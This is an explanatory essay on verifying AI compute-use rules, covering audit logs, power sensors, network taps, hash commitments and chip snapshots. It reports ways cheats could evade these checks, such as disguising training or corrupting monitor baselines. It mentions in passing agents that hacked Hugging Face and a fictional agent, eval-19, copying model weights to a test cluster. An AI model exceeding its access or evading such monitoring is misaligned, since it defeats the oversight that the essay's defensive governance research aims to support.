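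About every two weeks, the company would publish its figures, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute outside that category went to capabilities work, the sample would contain at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If the true share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent for one report but 97 percent over six reports, or about three months. These odds assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description and that the log includes the project.

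### The audit itself

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two tasks. The first is to check that the compute the auditor can see matches the claimed allocation, and the second is to check that there is no other compute. The log is the main evidence for the first task. The second also requires an inventory of chips.

The public could do little of this with the published figures. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from public disclosures by 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21 percent of them using the information released with them. The AI Futures Project therefore wanted auditors to have the same access as a privileged employee.

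Even with that access, they would have an enormous amount to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help analyse the evidence, and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise METR's usage limit, which ended up at ten times its initial level. The investigators still had doubts about the AI's truthfulness.

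That was one incident, whereas an allocation audit would cover everything the company did, every two weeks. The auditor would therefore have to work from samples and rely heavily on AI. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the audit methods would also need frequent revision. Chip-hours will probably remain a useful measure, but the list of activities that count as capabilities work will probably become outdated.

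### What a security team could use

METR's investigators relied on transcripts that OpenAI's own security staff would have wanted too, and several fields in Dean and Larsen's database would likewise suit both users:

| Field | Auditor | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| User | Separates customers from staff | Identifies the account to investigate |
| Time window | Puts chip-hours in the right report | Helps to reconstruct an incident |
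| Model | Reveals use of a restricted model | Narrows down what an intruder could reach |
| Agent or job that started the job | Traces research that AI agents carry out | Leads back to the first compromised account |
| Code and datasets | Main basis for classification | Can expose an unauthorised program |
| Capabilities or other work | Central | Of little use |
| Reads and copies of weights | Not in the proposal | Central |

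Recording the links between jobs may be the most valuable addition for security. When an AI agent starts a job that starts another agent, the name on the last entry is little help in identifying who is responsible, so an investigator needs the whole chain.

The proposal requires the model field for inference and monitoring but not for research jobs, even though a disloyal researcher could use a research job to load the weights. A shared log would need the field for research jobs too.

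A larger gap is that the database measures compute, and copying a file uses hardly any. The fictional agent eval-19 copied a 1.9-terabyte model to a test cluster using storage and network equipment but no AI chips, so a log of chip-hours would not record the transfer. It also would not record a failed attempt to open the weights, which a security team would want to know about immediately.

Adding weight access to the log would probably help the auditor as well, though Lifland doesn't suggest it. One rule Lifland discusses would make companies wait before using a new model internally. To enforce it, auditors have to confirm that the model isn't running on any of the company's chips. A record of where each copy of the weights went would give them a shorter list of places to look, though the list would miss any copy made outside the log.

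### Why one log might be better than two

None of these papers argues for a single record on grounds of cost, but the argument is easy to make. Internal security and outside verification both need software that captures every job, storage for the records, and staff to correct mistakes. A company with two systems would pay for all this twice and have to explain every disagreement between them. Sharing one system would save nothing on auditors, and little on classification because the security team doesn't much need it.

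A log in daily use may also be harder to fake than a report written for inspectors, though this is an inference. Heim and colleagues come closest to saying it when they propose verifying customers' activity with billing data, but their reason is that the data already exist.

Suppose a company wants to hide job 88213, the fictional training job that kept 4,096 chips busy for 66 hours. If it deletes the entry, the staff who plan capacity find thousands of chips that appear neither free nor in use, and the security team finds a program running on machines with no recorded job. If it changes the job's owner instead, another team's budget shows 270,336 chip-hours that the team never used. The company has to involve all of these people in the deception or keep them away from the data. To falsify a report that three people write for a regulator, it would need only those three to stay quiet.

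The argument is strongest when someone outside the company also depends on the log entry. Customers dispute bills for services they didn't receive, and a cloud company wants payment for every chip it rents out. A developer that trains on its own chips has no customer to bill for that work. Its staff might notice a job missing from the log, but managers could tell them the project was confidential, which would sound plausible at an AI company.

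The company could also keep an honest log for its daily work and show the auditor an edited copy. That would remove the benefit of daily use, so the auditor needs access to the live system. The auditor could then pick a busy machine at random and look up its entry, much as a nuclear inspector picks a container from the shelf and looks for it in the accounts.

The argument from liability comes from Dean and Larsen. They propose that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with serious penalties for misreporting, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying.

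One of the remaining risks on their list is a conspiracy inside the company that its leaders don't know about. Staff who secretly run jobs against the leadership's orders are insiders in the security team's sense, so executives who looked for them to protect themselves would be doing some of the security team's work. Dean and Larsen don't take this last step. (Liability might also tempt a company to log less.)

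### How much could slip through

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under considerable pressure to cheat. Their diagram marks seven kinds of attack, five between the chips and the database and two between the database and the published figures.

Dean and Larsen worry most about the use of compute outside the company's accounts and the classification of capabilities work as something else. A company could drift into either without deliberately lying, because once it has a target to meet, its staff have a reason to decide every borderline case in its favour. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. That wouldn't stop executives who are willing to lie, and they also list deception by executives among the remaining risks.

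They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure, but they summarise the estimate without saying what the 6 percent is a share of. For a company that reports capabilities work at exactly the 15 percent cap, the true figure could be as high as 21 percent if the error is a share of all its compute, but no more than 15.9 percent if it is a share of the reported capabilities work. The first reading seems more natural, since the disclosure gives everything else as a share of total compute.

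Whether an error of that size is acceptable depends on the rule. For the made-up company in the table, cutting capabilities work from 66 percent to 21 percent would still remove about two-thirds of it. But at a company with a million chips, a 1 percent error over a year could hide one training run above California's threshold, and a 6 percent error could hide seven. An audit with this margin of error could support a general slowdown but be nearly useless for enforcing a ban on individual runs.

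The estimate is also tentative. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they aren't very confident in any given detail. Lifland reports medium confidence in the broader case for disclosures.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects verification by totals. It argues that totals, such as the split between training and inference, provide too little information to expose covert development, and that a verifier needs tamper-evident records of individual jobs. This objection applies mainly to people who see only the published figures. An auditor with full access to Dean and Larsen's database would see individual jobs, though the developer would still have written the entries.

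The essay also calls for ways to find hidden jobs, but an audit of the log doesn't cover undeclared sites, a weakness it shares with early nuclear inspection. Even for known chips, the auditor may want evidence from a source the developer doesn't control, such as the current sensor that Kimpson tested.

The checks needed depend on who the prover is. For rules within the United States, the AI Futures Project judged in August that embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough. It thought that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Under a treaty between rival states, a government could order the company to falsify its log, shield the executives from liability, and punish anyone who talked to inspectors. States may also be able to tamper with equipment or its supply chain. For international agreements, the group therefore wants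 stronger checks built on hardware, such as taps on network cables, and early steps to limit "dark compute", the unmonitored chips that fall outside an agreement.

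## Giving the verifier its own instruments

A government that orders a company to falsify its log can also order it to change the supporting records. To hide job 88213, staff would delete the scheduler's entry, add 270,336 chip-hours to the idle total and write repair tickets to explain the idle time. An auditor who compared these records would find they agreed. To catch the deception, the auditor needs evidence that neither the company nor the government can edit, such as readings from an instrument the auditor owns.

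Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes a developer examining a system it fully controls from an outsider who sees only the signals that the system's operator sends. If a security team doubts its log, it can inspect the machine, but a verifier who doubts the same log may have nothing else to look at.

An operator could falsify even data that come straight from the chips. AI chips report their own power use, temperature and clock speed, but the operator controls the software that reads out these figures. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator could invent the figures, or replay a recording of permitted work while a hidden job runs. Better analysis wouldn't help, because the data would already be false when the verifier received them.

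Most people who favour giving verifiers their own instruments are thinking of treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheat is a state with ample resources. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it. The instruments are not being designed to catch a disloyal employee, so their value to a security team is a separate question.

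### Four things to verify

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They started from a framework that the IAEA uses and arrived at four claims for a verifier to check. Applied to the fictional developer, the claims are:

1. The declarations are accurate. Job 88213 really did turn larch-0.7 into larch-0.8, with the code and data that the developer stated.
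2. The declared work follows the rules. For instance, larch-0.8 is under the cap on training and has passed any required tests.
3. The known chips did nothing else. No undeclared job ran in data centre C.
4. There are no hidden chips. Neither the developer nor its government has another cluster large enough to break the rules.

A cheat needs only one gap, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part, though small violations in several parts could also add up. Baker and colleagues cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A short round of further training, or a stolen model running on a few machines, would be too small for most of their methods to catch reliably.

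### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues assembled six "layers" of verification from the literature and 18 expert interviews. Each could in principle cover all four claims on its own, so a verifier with several layers could still check the claims if one layer failed.

| Layer | What it could show | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data produced each model or answer, in certificates that the chip signs | Chips secure enough to withstand a state that owns them |
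| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared jobs | Taps for the fastest links, and a method for analysing what they record |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof cases, and good models of how much power a job needs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Little technology, but proof that staff would speak up |
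| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | A reliable way to recognise practised liars |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even if the prover doesn't cooperate | A way for third countries to check the findings |

The first layer would give the most precise evidence, but the verifier would have to trust the chips under inspection. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

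Taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But to keep errors small, a verifier might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less exact.

The last three layers rely on people and could start soonest. They work because a large project now involves hundreds of staff, who would all have to keep it secret. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to weaken as AI takes over more of the staff's work. The researchers also think a cheat could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart reached much the same view a year earlier, but added that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras without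 new technology.

### What researchers have tested since

In 2026 researchers began to test the sensor layer, so far only on single chips and in simulations. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a recent Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and everything else. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on models outside its training data. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power when the program updates the weights and the chip mostly waits for its memory.

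They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even though it had no examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with occasional updates to a small add-on to the model, and the classifier detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

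Kimpson reversed the method by recording permitted work and flagging whatever looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways it had no examples of. The test used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, tiny by current standards.

A meter on the cable into the building would be far easier to install than one on each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated power data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in unison, about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. Two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of observations.

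The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same quality. That much extra compute could deter cheating even when detection is uncertain. But in the simulation the main job accounted for 90 percent of the peak AI load, and several smaller training runs counted as normal background. A hidden job that used only a few percent of the chips would look much like that background.

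Network taps are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that fingerprint all data entering and leaving a cluster. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar design that is still at the design stage.

### Balancing the chip-hours

The third claim, that known chips did nothing undeclared, calls for compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart describe the argument that a data centre would make: it keeps a registry of its chips' activities, the verifier confirms the entries, and the two sides then show that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. For a fictional developer with 100,000 chips, the balance for 30 days might be:

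```
available        100,000 chips x 720 hours    72 million chip-hours
verified jobs                                 68 million
metered idling                                 2 million
unexplained                                    2 million
```

The figures in the idle row come from power meters, so they don't depend on the log. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an idle A100, an older Nvidia chip, drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Its rated maximum is 400 watts.

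The unexplained 2 million chip-hours equal about 2,800 chips running all month. If each chip can do 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and a hidden job uses 40 percent of that capacity, the job could perform 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. A developer that trained the same model this way every month would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half months.

How much that matters depends on the rule's threshold. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, as was the one in Executive Order 14110, and the same remainder would take almost three years to reach it. A developer with ten such sites could reach it in three and a half months if it could combine their spare capacity. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is becoming easier, because distributed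 training methods could let separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together.

### Why the sums are inexact

The 72 million figure is fairly reliable because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and a meter on each server can show when it is running. Most of the uncertainty is in the 68 million figure.

The verifier can check what the declared jobs calculated, for example by replay, which means running a sample of the work again on a trusted machine. That gives a number of operations, and the verifier still has to work out how many hours an honest developer would have needed for them. One of three methods that Baker and colleagues consider is to assume that the developer worked efficiently:

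chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

In the example, the declared jobs come to 9.8 × 10^25 operations. The peak is 3.6 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, so at 40 percent utilisation the formula gives 68 million chip-hours. If the developer's engineers secretly raise utilisation to 42 percent, the same jobs take 64.8 million chip-hours, which frees 3.2 million for hidden work. The balance still shows 2 million unexplained chip-hours, but the developer has 5.2 million to spare, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in less than six weeks.

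A cautious verifier could assume a utilisation that hardly anyone achieves, say 50 percent. The formula would then account for only 54.4 million chip-hours, and an honest developer would have to explain the remaining 15.6 million. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice and help the developer reach it. They accept that this would mean handing over technology, which could be unwelcome between rivals.

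The second method estimates the number of operations from the power draw and compares it with the declared number. Even an honest developer's figures may not match, because training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which can be faster than fetching them from memory. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, counting each operation once, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because of repeated work. If the verifier doesn't allow for repetition, the extra 5 × 10^24 operations look like a hidden job. If the verifier allows every developer 50 percent extra, one who avoids repetition could hide a job of that size. The parties could ban recomputation, but Baker and colleagues say this would make training much less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference doesn't normally involve recomputation.

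The larger problem is that energy is a poor guide to the number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues write the power draw as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes and P₀ is the power for everything else. The meter gives only P. On the A100, r ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of about 25. The number format made the most difference, since operations on short, low-precision numbers are cheap. The data also mattered, because multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying numbers that make many transistors switch.

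An operator can run the declared job on data that need little energy, let the verifier assume that the data needed a lot, and use the difference for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on a real chip, assuming that the verifier knew the number format of the declared work. The total energy matched that of an honest run, yet the chip did hidden work equal to 41 percent of what it could have done in that time in the declared format. Their formula gives a worst case of 116 percent. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work in a lower-precision format runs up to twice as fast.

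They could reduce the limit to 5.9 percent, but only on the generous assumptions that the verifier reruns the declared work, that it knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which no deployable method can yet establish, and that the hidden work resembles one of the two language-model calculations they measured. They don't extend the result from one chip to a building. If the same fraction held for all 100,000 chips, it would allow about 1.5 × 10^25 low-precision operations a month, roughly five times the unexplained remainder in the balance.

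The third method compares the detailed pattern of the power draw with the pattern each declared job should produce, much as Kimpson's monitor does. It relies more on identifying the kind of work a chip is doing than on counting its operations. Tests so far suggest that current and power readings are much better for identifying the kind of work, so they would suit checking a ban on training at a site that should only serve customers. A cap on total FLOP is harder to check, and a limit on capabilities research is harder still, because a training run for safety research may draw power just like any other.

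### Chips outside the balance

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the fourth claim, that no chips are hidden, to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They cite Epoch AI, a research group that had located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. It had traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and hundreds of thousands of chips or more had no known owner.

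Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions about speed and utilisation, a site just below that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. It would provide 7.2 million chip-hours a month, more than three times the unexplained remainder at the fictional developer. Past a certain point, the verifier would therefore gain more from a better search for unknown data centres than from better meters in the known ones.

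Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them, so inspectors could record new chips at the factory and follow each one to its data centre. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including the one by Harack and colleagues, have a registry of chip locations. For chips already sold, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, relies partly on sales records. It argues that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace.

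*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed and train a frontier model on them. The cluster would need about 150 megawatts, which an undersea cable could deliver, and the sea would cool it. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and even reseating a cable would be difficult in a sealed steel capsule underwater. A determined state could install many spares, but Teague and colleagues think it would more probably build underground or disguise the site as a factory. Satellites would have their best chance of spotting an underwater site during construction, when the state would need large shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships.

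### What the log still has to supply

A verifier with its own instruments still needs the developer's records. Replaying a job requires the original code and data, and a network tap is useful only if the verifier knows what traffic the declared jobs should produce. Kimpson's monitor needs a recording of permitted work on the operator's own chips, and the operator can corrupt that recording by training in secret while the verifier is making it.

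Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 five-second windows, about 28 minutes. Adding just 18 windows of training to these, or 90 seconds, made the monitor miss every window of one disguised run. The monitor raised no false alarms that might have warned the verifier. A test with undisguised training would not have revealed the fault either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of it.

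The verifier can therefore use its instruments to check the compute-usage log, much as an inspector uses scales to check a plant's accounts. This gives the verifier better evidence, but the parties lose much of the saving from keeping a single record because they have to pay for both the log and the instruments.

The security team gains less. A current probe can show that a chip is training a model when the log lists it as idle, which would help if an employee had run a private job and deleted the entry. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used magnetic signals to catch people secretly mining cryptocurrency on GPUs. But the probe cannot show who started the job. Like a log of chip-hours, it would also miss the copy of larch-0.8 that eval-19 made. A network tap could record 1.9 terabytes leaving the weight store, but only the weight-access log would show that two people had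 approved the transfer.

One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals might serve both users well. They suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text to and from customers, but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. They intend this as a barrier to large training runs, but it would also obstruct thieves. At 10 megabits a second, copying 1.9 terabytes out of the group would take almost 18 days. Because the limit would work without recording anything, it would reduce the need for a shared record.

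### Another way in for thieves

A developer has good reason to refuse a verifier's equipment next to its most valuable files. Baker and colleagues warn that a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They propose simple, published designs that both sides have examined. The party being inspected would scan the devices, take some apart at random and keep them off the internet, and inspectors could read them on site. But each device would still need this scrutiny, and a developer with 100,000 chips might have as many devices.

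Encryption puts internal security and outside verification in conflict. A security team may want to encrypt the traffic between chips so that an intruder on the network can't read the weights. Baker and colleagues say that a tap on encrypted traffic is useful only if the verifier has the key, and anyone who steals the key from the verifier can read the traffic too.

Even a sensor that works as intended can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and, in some cases, its weights. The detail that helps a verifier identify a job could also help a thief who gets hold of the recordings. A verifier might need less detail, however. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the classifier performed almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate by a factor of 256.

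## Sharing the evidence but splitting its custody

In the third position, one device captures the evidence, the developer keeps the contents, and the verifier receives only short fingerprints that would expose any later change. The main attraction is that thieves can't steal recordings of the developer's traffic from a verifier that never holds them. The security team and the verifier would work from the same evidence, and neither could change it undetected. The most detailed design comes from Cankaya and colleagues, who wrote it for treaties between rival states, so the case for also using it against thieves has to rely on other work.

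### Fingerprints of data

The fingerprint is a hash, a string of fixed length that a computer calculates from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a single word or an entire model into 64 characters. These are the first 16 for two words that differ in one letter:

```
hello    2cf24dba5fb0a30e
Hello    185f8db32271fe25
```

Anyone who applies the method to the same data gets the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the data, or to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. A developer can therefore give the verifier the hash of a record today and produce the record next year if the verifier asks. If anyone has changed even a single character in the meantime, the record's hash won't match the one the verifier holds. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment.

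Suppose the fictional developer hashes the entry for job 88213 on the night the job ends. If it later relabels the job from "training" to "testing", the new entry will have a different hash. (If the label was false from the start, the hash will match perfectly.)

Short records need extra care because a verifier could guess their contents and check each guess against the hash. If it knew everything in an entry except the job type, and there were only five job types, it could hash all five versions and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues face the same problem with chatbots, which often send their answers one token at a time. A model might have 200,000 possible tokens, and a verifier could hash every one in advance.

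To make the text harder to guess from its hash, they suggest covering more text with each hash, either by sending at least ten tokens at a time or by calculating one hash for every 100 packets of data. They estimate that a chip built for Bitcoin mining could try about 5 × 10^20 hashes in a month, which is enough to guess nearly four arbitrary tokens, or about seven if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step.

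The verifier must also choose what to check after the developer has committed. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking how scientists trained a model, the scientist first records a hash that covers the saved stages of the training run. A random number generated afterward, such as one from the next block of a blockchain, then determines which segments another scientist will recompute. Because the first scientist can't predict the choice, faking any segment is risky.

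### Where the taps sit

Cankaya and colleagues put their device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Traffic from the internet normally arrives encrypted, so they place the device just behind the point where the data centre decrypts it.

If the developer also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device hashes the encrypted data and the developer stores the keys with its own records. This partly addresses the worry that someone could steal the keys from a verifier who held them. The developer would use the old keys only in the facility where the two sides check records, and only after it had stopped encrypting traffic with them.

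Data travels in packets, each with addressing information and contents. The device standardises the addressing information and the timing, so the contents are almost the only part that can carry a message. It then hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets together and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate fibre.

The number of packets covered by each hash is a compromise. Hashing every packet separately would produce an enormous list, while a single hash for a whole month would be easy to store, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computing.

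The verifier stores each hash and its arrival time. The developer stores the contents and an index of the requests and answers that each hash covers, for as long as the agreement requires. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, and assuming the data is packaged very wastefully, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the verifier would need 200 petabytes of storage a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and the developer 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for the developer's share would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. With one hash for every 100 packets, the verifier's share would fall to 2 petabytes.

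### How a challenge works

Suppose that each hash covers 150 packets. The model answers one customer in 120 packets and the next in 70. The first hash then covers the whole of the first answer and 30 packets of the second, and the other 40 packets go under the next hash. A challenge to the first hash would go as follows:

1. The verifier picks the hash at random from its list and sends it to the developer.
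2. The developer looks it up in the index, finds the two requests, and enters them with the answers into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured.
3. The cluster replays the requests through the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them.
4. The verifier learns whether the result matches its hash, but doesn't see the requests or the answers.

If enough challenges succeed, the verifier can be fairly confident that the cluster spent nearly all its time on the declared work.

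Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes two ways a challenge can fail. If the developer can't produce data that match the hash, it has failed outright. If the data match but the replay gives a different result, the developer may have described the job falsely or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. Each side would run the check on its own machines, and if the results differed, none would leave the cluster.

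Cankaya also suggests that developers label ranges of hashes, for example as a file download or an answer to a customer, so that the verifier can choose which hashes to challenge. The labels needn't be trustworthy because the cluster can check them. Since the contents stay in storage, the verifier can later recheck old records with better software, and anyone cheating would have to guess what that software might find.

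### Checking the device itself

The developer may fear that the device secretly passes information to the verifier, and the verifier may fear that the developer has tampered with it. A chip that both sides trust would address both fears, but Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

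Cankaya and colleagues rely on optical splitters instead. A splitter divides the light in one cable between two, and can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives. The developer can recalculate the hashes from its own data and would notice if the device had sent anything else. The hashes also pass through equipment that the developer controls, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that they come out unchanged.

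The device needs random numbers for some of the addressing information, and neither side would accept numbers the other had chosen. The two sides therefore use a coin flip with commitments. Each side picks heads or tails and commits to its choice, and then both reveal their choices. The result is 0 if the choices match and 1 if they differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to choose before it knew the other's choice.

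Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to decide which jobs the rules should allow, work out how to replay them, and look for undeclared data centres. Someone also has to guard the building so that every connection to the outside goes through the device. A tap at the boundary is meant to stop a hidden job's results from leaving unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the job from running inside.

The checks would be imperfect. In the worst case the paper considers, the operator of a site with 200,000 GPUs could still get about 40 megabits a second past them, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. The paper makes closing this gap the main target for further work.

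### The same tap and a thief

If a thief sends larch-0.8 out over the network, 1.9 terabytes have to cross the boundary that the device monitors. The developer's security team could watch its own copy of the traffic and raise an alarm during the transfer.

The verifier's hashes could also help the security team. An insider who controls the company's storage might delete the record of the transfer, but couldn't delete the hashes that the verifier already holds. If the verifier later challenged the company to produce the data for those hashes, some of it would be missing. For the same reason, investigators could trust the records that matched their hashes, even if they suspected the staff who had kept them.

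Cankaya and colleagues don't claim that their device would detect theft by outsiders or staff. They call their problem "structurally similar to an insider threat", but the problem is secret communication between a developer and its own hardware.

Security engineers want control over much the same boundary. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that would protect finished models from the most capable states. The facilities would be made of strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Cankaya also uses data diodes, on the link that carries the verifier's challenges. The two projects could probably share some parts and expertise, although RAND designed its facilities purely for security.

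A boundary tap would still miss a thief who walked out with a hard drive. It would also miss the copy that agent eval-19 made if test cluster E is in the same building as the weight store. To record that copy, the developer would need taps on the internal storage network. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that such taps would show which weights the machines load or save. Their record would be the closest thing in these designs to an independent weight-access log. But traffic inside a data centre is so heavy that these taps would probably have to record only random samples.

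### What random checks can find

Whether samples are good enough depends on what the user is looking for. Let p be the share of records that are false and k the number that the verifier challenges at random. Each challenge misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one. With that share of false records, the chance is nearly the same whether the log holds a million records or a trillion.

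Random challenges suit a verifier looking for a large undeclared job, because hiding the job would take many false records, but a theft may leave only one record. If a weight-access log has a million entries and one of them records a theft, 3,200 random challenges have a 0.32 percent chance of including it. The verifier would have to challenge 960,000 entries to have a 96 percent chance.

| Random challenges | 1% of records false | 0.1% of records false | One theft entry in a million |
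|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,200 | More than 99.9% | 96% | 0.32% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 1% |

The odds of catching a thief improve if the thief sends a whole model past a network tap, because the tap divides the transfer among many hashes. On the wasteful assumptions that Cankaya and colleagues use for storage, a site with 100,000 GPUs sends out about 3,500 terabytes a day. The 1.9 terabytes of larch-0.8 would be 0.055 percent of that, and 3,200 challenges to the day's hashes would have an 83 percent chance of hitting some part of the stolen model. But the challenges would come only after the whole copy had left the site. A single hash could also cover a few pages of notes on a secret training method, so the chance of catching that theft would be almost zero.

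A security team therefore has to examine every record, preferably as it arrives. This is practical because the first checks take little effort, as software can compare each transfer with the approved tickets and flag any without one.

The verifier's checks take far more computing power because someone has to repeat the computation or prove that it was correct. Cankaya considers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could convince the verifier without a trusted cluster. With current software, one GPU could produce about 108 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. In that time, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs would answer about 17 billion requests, so proving every answer would take nearly 160 million GPUs. If 100 GPUs instead generated proofs for a random sample of answers and none failed in a day, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of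 the answers broke the rules.

Taps that record only samples of the internal traffic would suit the verifier better than the security team.

### Records made by the chips

The chips could also produce the evidence themselves, an idea older than the boundary tap. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally stop at a random moment and hash the part of a model's weights in their memory. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer would keep the original weights and a full account of the training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would later examine some of the chips, read the hashes, and ask the developer to show which run had produced them.

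Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine if each chip took a snapshot about every ten days. If a company with 100,000 H100s trained a model with twice the compute allowed by a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching it within 30 days. If the limit were 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, they would need to examine only 60 a year, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips.

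Checking for runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take roughly 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That estimate is based on 10 million chips, about half the number Epoch AI now counts.

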